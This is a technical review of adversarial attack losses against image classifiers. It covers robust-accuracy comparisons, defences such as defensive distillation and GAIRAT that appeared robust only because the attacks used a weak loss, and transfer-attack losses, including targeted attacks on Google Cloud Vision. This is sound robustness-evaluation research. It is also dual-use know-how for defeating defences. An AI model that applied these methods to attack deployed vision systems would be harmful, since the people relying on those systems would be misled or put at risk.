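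The probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the margin on all 29 models. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points and was largest on ImageNet. But this comparison leaves out MIFPE, which Xie and colleagues tested separately with the same PGD strategy. MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, usually by about half a point. The exception was the ImageNet "Mixing" model, where robust accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin.

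The choice of loss can also change how "Mixing" models rank. Among the ten CIFAR-10 models, the "Mixing" model ranks first under PGD with cross-entropy, at 74.96%, but third under AutoAttack, at 68.06%. On ImageNet, the "Mixing" model ranks first under both attacks, but its lead over the Swin-L transformer shrinks from 8.1 points under PGD to 1.05 under AutoAttack.

### How a better search shrinks the effect of the loss

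Xie and colleagues built the Probability Margin Attack by taking Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition and replacing the logit margin with the probability margin. Both attacks spend the first 25 steps on one term of their margin and the other 75 on the full loss, with one run each. Comparing them isolates the change of loss within a stronger search, and the same change within plain PGD provides a baseline:

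| Gain from using probabilities in the margin | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain PGD | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| In the two-stage attack | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The better search removes most of the advantage of the better loss. On ImageNet, the two-stage attack lowers accuracy by 1.7 points when it uses the logit margin but by only 0.6 when it uses the probability margin. Improving the loss and improving the search therefore reveal many of the same adversarial examples, so adding their separate gains would exaggerate the benefit of using both.

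The choice of loss matters even less in targeted attacks. On the CIFAR-10 models, Xie and colleagues ran the Probability Margin Attack first and then added a targeted APGD attack on nine classes, using the probability margin, DLR or the ordinary margin as the loss. The second attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.52 points, and on any one model the results for the three losses differed by at most 0.06 points. Adding an untargeted cross-entropy attack instead lowered robust accuracy by no more than 0.03 points.

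APGD's effect also depends on the loss. Replacing plain PGD with APGD made MIFPE weaker on all ten CIFAR-10 models, by 0.05 to 1.47 points, but made the probability margin stronger on eight of them. The likely reason is that APGD relies on the loss value, which is a poor measure of progress under MIFPE but not under the probability margin. On ImageNet, however, MIFPE's results with the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points.

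The Probability Margin Attack took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and, on average, left accuracy only 0.08 to 0.16 points higher. Combined with the targeted attack, it lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, which lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's figure by 0.99 points on "Mixing" and by at most 0.18 points on the other nine. AutoAttack therefore still overestimates robustness, though on most leading models current attacks reveal only a small overestimate.

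### A million images

All these comparisons use test sets of at most tens of thousands of images. Xie and colleagues also built CC1M, a set of a million images taken from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures. They removed missing images and meaningless icons, scored the rest by local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how unusual an image is, and kept the million images with scores closest to the median.

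They evaluated the top ImageNet models from RobustBench on CC1M and report a significant gap between these results and those on the ordinary ImageNet test set. The larger number of images can't by itself explain a consistent gap, because a bigger random sample from the same source reduces chance variation without shifting the expected accuracy. With a true robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 0.05 for a million. A systematic difference must come from the images themselves or from how answers are scored, since CC3M has captions instead of ImageNet's class labels.

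A million images would help more in separating attack losses whose results are nearly equal. But losses tested on the same images already share most of the chance variation, because the same images are easy to attack with all of them. A set filtered to remove unusual images may also miss the cases where the losses differ most.

### Current practice

AutoAttack remains the usual reference. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool that RobustBench currently uses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four components that Croce and Hein chose for it in 2020. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) followed RobustBench in using AutoAttack to rank existing models, covering 71 CIFAR-10 and 21 ImageNet defences.

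Neither MIFPE nor the probability margin is part of this standard, although on most models a single run with either is stronger than one with untargeted DLR or cross-entropy. The evidence gives little reason to revise the published rankings, because AutoAttack's targeted runs already find nearly all the adversarial examples that the newer losses find. Using the newer losses would mainly make evaluation faster, as with Al-Najjar and Jelasity's single-run attacks.

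Small test samples can make these differences hard to detect. *Reducing information dependency* ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. That is precise enough to expose a broken defence, but not to show that one robust model is half a point better than another.

### When each loss wins

The table below gives the results for deterministic models. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy, and unless stated otherwise they come from untargeted attacks.

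| Loss | Where it wins | By how much | Where it does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Beats the margin and DLR on 14 of 40 models, including YOPO (Yu and Xu) | 0.06 to 0.97 over the margin | Up to 85 points behind DLR on a model without adversarial training (Croce and Hein) |
| Margin | Beats cross-entropy on 16 of 19 CIFAR-10 models (Yu and Xu) | Median of 2.0 on those 16 | Up to 27 points behind DLR with APGD (Croce and Hein) |
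| DLR | Beats the margin clearly on five of 43 models (Croce and Hein) | 3 to 27 with APGD | About 0.6 behind the margin on average on the other 38 |
| Probability margin | Beats cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on all 29 leading models (Xie and colleagues) | 0.03 to 1.56 over the best of the three | Behind MIFPE on 28 of the 29 |
| MIFPE | Beats cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on all 40 models (Yu and Xu) | On CIFAR-10, medians of 2.6 over cross-entropy and 0.8 over the margin | 3.3 behind the probability margin on one ImageNet model (Xie and colleagues) |
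| T-MIFPE | Beats or ties MIFPE on all 15 CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity attacks (Yu) | Median of 0.03 | 0.02 and 0.08 behind MIFPE on two ImageNet models |
| GAMA | Beats T-MIFPE on four CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models (Yu) | 0.14 to 0.36, with different step-size schedules | Nearly 40 behind MIFPE on neural level sets |
| Targeted DLR, nine runs | Beats five untargeted DLR runs in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST (Croce and Hein) | Median of 2.75 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 | Behind untargeted DLR on six of nine MNIST models |

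## Defences that looked robust because of the loss

Changing the attack loss shifts robust accuracy by a few percentage points on most defended models, but for a small number of them, whether the defence appears to work at all depends on the loss. In the best-documented cases, the developers had changed the training loss or the network's last layer, and attacks designed for ordinary logits then failed even though adversarial examples were easy to find.

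### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks in turn. The first learns from ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, again with its logits divided by T. At test time, the second network classifies images without dividing its logits.

The developers first tested defensive distillation against an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. The attack picks two pixels at a time and turns them fully on or off, until the network predicts a chosen target class or the attack has changed 112 pixels. Distillation cut its success rate from about 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

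The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, retrained the defence on MNIST with T = 100. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one. The logits grow because they are divided by T during training, and the network learns larger ones to compensate. To give the true class a probability of 0.99 against a single rival, it needs a gap of 4.6 after dividing by 100, and so a gap of 460 before. At test time the division is removed and the full gap of 460 remains, far above the gap of about 103 at which the cross-entropy gradient underflows in single precision. The gradient is then zero, so a fast gradient sign attack leaves the image unchanged.

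Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, only for the attack, and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also changed the rule for choosing pixels and picked one pixel at a time instead of two. The attack now reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to the distilled network, but it shows no sign that distillation made the network more robust.

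The repaired attack picks the pixel with the largest value of twice the target probability's derivative minus the sum of all ten probabilities' derivatives. Probabilities always add up to one, so their derivatives sum to zero, and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Targeted cross-entropy would rank the pixels in the same order, so the repaired attack is close to an ordinary cross-entropy attack on rescaled logits.

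Carlini and Wagner's account of why the original attack failed is less convincing. As published, that attack ranked pixels by a product of two logit derivatives, and they argue that larger logits made the ranking worse. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A better explanation appears in a footnote to their paper. The attack's developers told them that the attacks on distilled networks had used the softmax outputs, whose gradients do vanish.

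In their next paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with the margin between logits, which needs no temperature, and succeeded on every image. They also broke the defence with adversarial examples made on another network, choosing ones that the other network misclassified with high confidence.

### Distances in place of logits

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced cross-entropy in training. Their network turns an image into a list of features g, and each class i has a fixed centre μ_i in the space of features. The centres all have length 10 and lie as far apart as possible. Training minimises

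½ · ‖g − μ_y‖²

so that images of class y gather around μ_y. At test time the network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and minus the distance to each centre serves as that class's logit.

The developers reported that this more than doubled the distance an attacker had to cover and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. Under 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, a small network (ResNet-32) kept 24.8% accuracy and a larger one (ResNet-110) kept 31.4%, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary ResNet-32.

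In Croce and Hein's comparison, the version reported at 31.4% kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 35.82%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found the cause by examining the logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry of the centres predicts these values. Ten centres, each 10 from the origin and spread as far apart as possible, have a squared distance of about 222 between any two. If the logits are negative squared distances, an image whose features sit exactly on its own centre has one logit of 0 and nine of about −222. (Tramèr and colleagues print the formula without the square, which would give about −15.) A gap of 200 is about twice what single precision can handle.

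This reminded them of distillation, so they tried the same repair, dividing the logits by a large constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, but they called even this small drop "worrying" because such a change to the logits should not help an attack. They described the change as a shift by a constant, but a shift would have left cross-entropy unchanged. As with neural level sets, a drop after division reveals a flaw in the first attack. However, the starting figure of 24% is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues obtained with a different loss, so the drop may not be due to the division alone.

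Dividing the logits removes the underflow, but the symmetry of the centres creates a second problem. When an image's features are at the centre of its class, μ_y, they are equally far from the other nine centres, so cross-entropy gives all nine wrong classes equal weight. Because the ten centres sum to zero, the average direction towards the other nine points from μ_y through the origin. The features must move a distance of 10 in that direction before another class is equally close, but only 7.5 if they move straight towards one other centre. The same cancellation occurs in Robey and colleagues' two-input classifier, in fewer dimensions. Dividing by a large constant makes the problem worse because it keeps the nine weights nearly equal even after the features have begun to move towards one class.

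Tramèr and colleagues finally dropped cross-entropy and minimised

‖g(x) − μ_i‖²

for each wrong class i in turn. With ε = 0.031, this left less than 0.5% accuracy.

### An adaptive attack that was not enough

According to the defence paper, Pang and colleagues tested their defence with PGD attacks on the training loss itself, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the evaluation used only standard cross-entropy attacks. The PGD attacks either pushed the features away from the centre of the true class or, in the targeted version, pulled them towards the centre of a chosen class. Apart from a factor of ½, the targeted version used the same loss as the attack that later broke the defence. That attack differed mainly in trying every wrong class.

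The untargeted version maximised the distance between an input's features and the centre of its true class. More steps could not fix the flaw in this objective, because features can move away from their own centre without approaching another. Suppose three classes have centres at (10, 0), (−5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7), and the first is the true class. The point (20, 0) has a squared distance of 100 from the true centre, but the network still classifies it correctly because the other two centres are much farther away. The point (3, 6) has a squared distance of only 85, and the network assigns it to the second class. The correctly classified point therefore scores higher on the attack's objective than the misclassified one.

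The developers' own results contained a hint of this:

| Network | ε | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 8/255 | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-110 | 8/255 | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-32 | 16/255 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 16/255 | 21.6% | 16.2% |

Any error that a targeted attack produces also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a good untargeted attack should never leave accuracy higher than a targeted one does. At ε = 16/255, the untargeted attack left accuracy 4 to 5 percentage points higher, so it must have missed adversarial examples on at least that share of the images.

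Pang and colleagues checked for gradient masking with ten steps of SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. As they took more samples per step, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% left by ten steps of PGD. They concluded that the robustness was real. But their SPSA attack maximised the same distance loss as PGD. A check of this kind can reveal bad gradients but not a bad loss, because a bad loss weakens both attacks.

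Their appendix also contains a sound untargeted loss, the squared distance to the true centre minus the squared distance to the nearest wrong one. This is a margin loss, but they used it only in an attack that minimises the Euclidean length of the change. The average change was 0.17 for the defended network, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network and more than 0.6 for adversarially trained ones, so under this loss the defence already looked closer to no defence than to adversarial training.

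The problem was harder to detect when the new loss was combined with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported 55.0% robust accuracy for this combination, about a point more than adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was 57.07% under APGD with cross-entropy, 44.56% under five untargeted DLR runs and 43.48% under AutoAttack. The model has real robustness, but the reported figure was more than 11 points too high, about ten times the claimed improvement.

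### Codewords and a chain of logarithms

Tramèr and colleagues broke another defence whose output layer caused numerical problems, this one by Verma and Swami. It gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The classifier then picks the class whose codeword best matches the predicted digits. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031.

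The defenders also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which can't be right. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one answer, which is correct for only one class in ten. The defenders had taken their plot of accuracy against ε, which included this result, as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as ε grew.

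In the code, each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, then through a logarithm and a softmax. Cross-entropy then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which alone brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong class, starting five times and counting a misclassification at any step as a success brought it below 5%. The changes to the output and loss account for at least 37 points of the roughly 52-point drop in accuracy, and the more thorough search accounts for the rest.

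### Reweighted adversarial training

In the third well-known case the attacker had to make the logits larger. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a defence known as GAIRAT, which starts from the idea that a network has too little capacity to fit every attacked training image. It therefore concentrates on images close to the boundary between classes. During training, it runs PGD on each image for up to K steps and counts the number of steps κ at which the network is still right. It then multiplies that image's loss by

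(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

and rescales the weights so that they average one. With λ = 0, an image that the network gets wrong from the start has a weight close to 1 before rescaling, one that survives half the steps has 0.5, and one that survives them all has about 0.00005.

The GAIRAT paper reports 53.76% accuracy for a large CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of PGD, 7 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Under PGD+, a longer attack with five starts of 40 steps each, GAIRAT's accuracy was 50.32%, and its lead was 4 points.

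In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues retrained the defence and multiplied its logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy. They did the same with an ordinary adversarially trained model and with one from "friendly" adversarial training, which trains on milder attacks:

| Defence | PGD-20, as reported | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, as reported | PGD+, logits × 10 |
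|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 9.9 points in the shorter attack and 7.1 in the longer one, leaving it below ordinary adversarial training. The columns compare different networks, since the reported figures come from the GAIRAT developers' own training runs. But Hitaj and colleagues also tried scale factors from 0.01 to 100 on each of their networks, and the attack was strongest at 10 for GAIRAT and at 1 for the other two.

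Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to GAIRAT biasing the network towards some training images. The low weights on other images may be what causes it. Ordinary training keeps widening the true class's lead even after the network classifies an image correctly. An image with almost no weight gets almost none of this training, so its logits may stay close together, and cross-entropy then spreads its gradient over too many classes until the attacker scales the logits up. Training could also reinforce the weakness. If PGD fails on an image because the logits are close together, GAIRAT treats the image as safe and lowers its weight, which keeps them close together.

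If this explanation is right, the margin loss should recover much of the lost strength without a scale factor. Hitaj and colleagues had not yet run AutoAttack or DLR on their network and named both as the next step. Even an attack with 200 small steps hardly lowered the accuracy. Unlike distillation, though, the defence did not collapse under the scaled attack, and about 43% of the images withstood it. In its conclusion, the GAIRAT paper concedes that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks".

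### Cases since 2024

Defences of this kind still appear. *Ensemble everything everywhere* is a defence that combines many predictions from one network using an operation called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack on a copy that uses a simple mean instead of CrossMax. The resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original network, which classified 88.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy fell to around 20 to 30%. Like Carlini and Wagner's division by T, the attack changes the function that supplies the gradient but not the function used to judge success.

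*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) trains networks on partly masked images and finds that they strongly resist standard gradient attacks but have almost no accuracy under APGD with DLR. The paper interprets this as a remaining weakness that the cross-entropy gradient doesn't reach. A simpler reading is that nearly every image had an adversarial example all along and the cross-entropy attacks missed it. The next version of the method adds a penalty on the variance of the logits and, without adversarial training, reportedly comes close to the 42.27% robustness of a TRADES model. This version should also be tested with targeted and gradient-free attacks, because the penalty acts directly on the scale of the logits, which has misled attacks before.

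*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) addresses some recent defences that add dummy classes to the output and treat a dummy prediction as harmless. Margin and DLR attacks try to raise any other class above the true one, and the dummy class is the easiest to raise. The attacks stop once it ranks highest, although the system has made no error, so AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimate the robustness of these models.

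The margin loss fails here because it counts the wrong outputs as errors. The gradient may be accurate, and rescaling the logits wouldn't help. An attacker can fix the loss by subtracting the highest score among the harmless outputs from the highest score among the outputs that would harm the system.

### Choosing a loss for a given defence

Tramèr and colleagues say that an attack loss should be easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy on a distilled network is hard to optimise because its gradient vanishes. Distance from the true centre is inconsistent, and so is an ordinary margin when the network has dummy classes.

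Whenever a defence changes the training loss, their first hypothesis is that cross-entropy no longer suits the network. They then examine the logits, as they did with Pang and colleagues' defence, and work out how the network reaches its decision at test time. The theory behind a defence is often long, while the decision rule may be as short as "pick the nearest centre", and the attack needs only the rule. They also recommend:

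- Keep the loss as close as possible to plain gradient ascent on the whole defended system, and add extra terms only after simpler attacks have failed.
- Try targeted losses, one wrong class at a time, since they are sometimes easier to write down than an untargeted one.
- Once the loss is sound, vary the optimiser, including attacks that don't use gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting attacks to a defence cannot be automated, though others have since built automatic searches for attack losses. Results on Pang and colleagues' defence partly support both views. Tramèr and colleagues needed two attempts to find a loss that worked, but targeted DLR, which was not adapted to the defence, left no image correctly classified. On the dummy-class defences, however, the standard package overestimates robustness until someone specifies which outputs matter.

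### How much a broken defence proves

Case reports tend to cover defences that fail, because an attacker who tries a dozen losses and lowers a model's accuracy by only half a point rarely publishes the result. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often the loss is to blame. Croce and Hein's survey gives a rough idea of scale. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure on 13 of 49 models, though not always because of the loss.

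Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences more carefully than most. They picked thirteen from leading conferences before knowing the outcome and reported on all of them. Their attacks lowered the accuracy of every one. But they wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so the sample doesn't represent defences in general. They list the choice of objective or its consistency as a theme in seven of the thirteen cases.

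Several of the other defences failed for reasons unrelated to the loss. One, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack then found adversarial examples for all the remaining images. An evaluator who had switched to a new loss and a longer search at the same time might have attributed the entire drop in accuracy to the new loss.

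A custom loss, like any other, can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, even if it closely follows the defence's design. Pang and colleagues built their attack around their own training loss and ran it for up to 200 steps with several restarts. Accuracy on the smaller network settled at about 25%, but a later attack that tried every class as the target reduced it to less than 0.5%.

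## Losses for attacks on models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can't see a model's parameters can't compute its gradients. They can still use a transfer attack, which means attacking a model they do have, the source model, and trying the altered image on the hidden one, the victim model. An attack on a known model can stop as soon as the prediction changes. But the victim's boundaries between classes are slightly different from the source's, so an image that only just crosses the source's boundary may not cross the victim's. The attacker therefore wants a loss that keeps pushing the image further after it crosses the source's boundary.

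### How far past the boundary

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured an attack's depth by the true class's rank among the 1,000 ImageNet classes after the attack. In an untargeted attack on the network ResNet-50, the margin loss, cross-entropy and their own new loss all made the network misclassify every image. But the true class fell to an average rank of 390 under the margin loss, 753 under cross-entropy and 1,000 under the new loss. On a second network, DenseNet-121, the new loss again pushed the true class down furthest, but the error rates for all three losses were similar (75.4% to 76.5%).

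Depth matters more in a targeted attack, where the victim model must output one particular class out of 1,000. When adversarial examples were generated on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and some standard techniques for improving transfer, DenseNet-121 misclassified 99.3% of images in the untargeted test. In the targeted test, it assigned the intended class to only 38.2% of images.

Most comparisons of targeted losses use 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition, sign steps, and ε = 16/255, twice the usual radius for CIFAR-10. They also use three aids: momentum, randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation, and smoothing the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that random resizing and padding alone helped substantially, while momentum alone or smoothing alone made little difference.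 The success rates below are the percentages of images that the victim model assigns to the target class.

### Why cross-entropy stops pushing

The gradient of a targeted cross-entropy attack shrinks as the probability p_t of the target class t approaches 1, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit z_t is p_t − 1. With only one other class, this derivative is −0.12 when z_t is 2 higher than the other logit, −0.0025 when it is 6 higher and −0.00005 when it is 10 higher. If the attacker minimises −z_t instead, the derivative is always −1.

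In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng and colleagues plotted the logits of 50 adversarial examples during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target class's lead over the other classes grew quickly for a few iterations and then levelled off at around 10. Under the loss −z_t, it kept growing for all 300 iterations.

The fading gradient can't fully explain this, because a sign step ignores the gradient's length. In exact arithmetic, sign steps on cross-entropy are the same as sign steps on log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), which has no upper bound. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, since single precision rounds the target's term in the gradient to zero only once the target's logit leads by about 17.

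Momentum could explain why fading gradients matter even when an attack uses only signs. An attack with momentum adds up past gradients and takes the sign of the sum. If it adds them at their original lengths, the large early gradients outweigh the small later ones, and the signs stop changing. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, call this "noise curing", and their published algorithm adds the gradients without rescaling. The usual momentum formula, however, first divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so fading shouldn't matter until rounding errors become significant.

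### Poincaré distance and a triplet term

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. They divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector u. The second vector, v, has 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 elsewhere. The loss to minimise is

L_Po = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The Poincaré distance applies to points inside a ball of radius 1, and it grows without limit near the edge. Li and colleagues expected the gradient to grow as u approached the target, which lies almost on the edge.

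With 1,000 classes, u hardly gets near the edge. If the other logits average 2 in absolute value and the target's is 30, the target's entry in u is only about 0.015. Scaling up all the logits doesn't change u, so it doesn't lower the loss. Li and colleagues found that the gradient grew only mildly over 20 iterations, and Weng and colleagues found that the target's lead levelled off under this loss too.

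The second part, a triplet loss, pushes the image away from the true class y. With the published settings, it simplifies to

L_Trip = max( (|z_y| − |z_t|) / ‖z‖ + 0.007, 0 )

and it enters the total with a weight of 0.01. The term switches off once |z_t| exceeds |z_y| by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector. For a vector of length 80, that is a difference of 0.56, so the term helps the image leave the true class but doesn't carry it far beyond.

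Li and colleagues attacked five of six networks at once and tested the results on the sixth, holding out each network in turn. After 20 iterations with random resizing, the average success rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with the triplet term added (Po+Trip).

### The plain logit and the number of iterations

Zhao and colleagues proposed the simplest alternative, minimising −z_t. They also objected that earlier work had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 iterations or fewer, long before they converged. Their own tests combined all three aids with steps of two brightness levels:

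| Source and victim | Iterations | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks to a similar sixth, average | 20 | 51.6% | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Five networks to a similar sixth, average | 100 | 87.7% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 20 | 26.9% | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 100 | 39.4% | 53.0% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 300 | 42.6% | 54.7% | 72.5% |
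| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 20 | 13.1% | 10.1% | 17.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 300 | 19.4% | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 300 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 100 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 300 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the plain logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 points after 20 iterations and by 29.9 after 300. In the ensemble test, which resembles Li and colleagues' own, Po+Trip is 5 points ahead of cross-entropy after 20 iterations but 3 points behind after 100. A comparison at 20 iterations therefore mostly measures which loss makes the fastest early progress.

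Every sign step here moves a pixel by at most two levels, however large the gradient is. Po+Trip's growing gradient therefore can't cause the overly large steps that Zhao and colleagues blame for its poor results. It can only give recent gradients more influence in the momentum sum.

Which loss works better also depends on the target class. When the target was the class the model ranked second on the original image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the plain logit loss on 83.8%. When the target was the class ranked last, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the plain logit loss on 52.8%. Cross-entropy probably does better on second-ranked targets because they have only the true class to overtake, and cross-entropy directly pushes that class down, while the plain logit loss ignores it.

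Zhao and colleagues also compared the plain logit with TTP, which trains an image generator for each target class on extra data. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP transferred slightly better at ε = 16/255 (79.6% against 75.9%) but worse at 8/255 (37.5% against 44.5%), so the size of the allowed change can also reverse a ranking.

The attackers also tested a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, on 100 images they had made on four networks with 300 iterations each. The system returned the target class for 18 images with the plain logit, 8 with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy. It no longer returned the true class for 51 images with the plain logit, 51 with cross-entropy and 44 with Po+Trip, so the plain logit outperformed cross-entropy only in the targeted test.

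### Relative cross-entropy

Zhang and colleagues' new loss subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes from the cross-entropy of the class of interest. In a targeted attack, the loss to minimise is

RCE = CE(z, t) − (1/K) · Σ_k CE(z, k)

Each cross-entropy is −z_k plus the same logarithm of summed exponentials. The logarithm cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

RCE = (average logit) − z_t

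The derivative with respect to the logits is 1/K − 1 for the target class and 1/K for every other class, however confident the model is. Zhang and colleagues also observed that a network's logits nearly always sum to almost zero, on both ordinary and attacked images. If the average logit stays near zero for small changes to the image, an attack takes practically the same steps with this loss as with the plain logit loss.

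The results fit this. With 200 iterations, all three aids and ResNet-50 as the source, the success rates at ε = 16/255 were:

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 38.2% | 55.3% | 70.2% |
| VGG-16 | 26.5% | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

Zhao and colleagues also used ResNet-50 to attack three of these victim models. For those three, these rates for relative cross-entropy fall between the rates they reported for the plain logit loss at 100 and 300 iterations. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the two losses as comparable.

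Relative cross-entropy also outperformed cross-entropy when neither was combined with any of the aids, though all the success rates were low. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on ResNet-152, relative cross-entropy succeeded on 9.9% of images and cross-entropy on 1.0%. Momentum can't explain that gap, because neither attack used it. The remaining explanations are the gradient's direction or, if the target class's lead grew large enough, rounding.

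The benefit of relative cross-entropy depends on the number of classes. Replacing cross-entropy with it raised targeted success from 93.4% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 for one pair of networks, and from 11.4% to 22.2% on CIFAR-100 for the corresponding pair. Zhang and colleagues also tested ImageNet examples on vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, whose architectures are very different from that of the convolutional source network, and report that relative cross-entropy beat the existing losses there too.

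### Calibrating the logits

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but made the logits smaller, so that the target's probability would take longer to approach 1. They tried three methods:

- Temperature: divide all the logits by a constant T. (In the MIFPE loss, T multiplies the logits instead.)
- Margin: divide them by the current gap between the two largest, as MIFPE does with T = 1.
- Angle: drop cross-entropy and maximise the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the target class's weight vector.

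The success rates after 300 iterations, at ε = 16/255 and with all three aids, were:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
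| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% | 61.9% | 44.7% | 13.9% |
| Plain logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
| Margin | 76.5% | 65.7% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 65.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 combined with angle | 82.4% | 72.2% | 61.9% | 2.3% |

At T = 100, cross-entropy performs almost exactly like the plain logit and weights all the rival classes almost equally, as relative cross-entropy does. At a very small T, it is close to the margin loss. Most of the proposals thus amount to choosing a value of T, and for ResNet-50 the best value tested is an intermediate one, T = 5.

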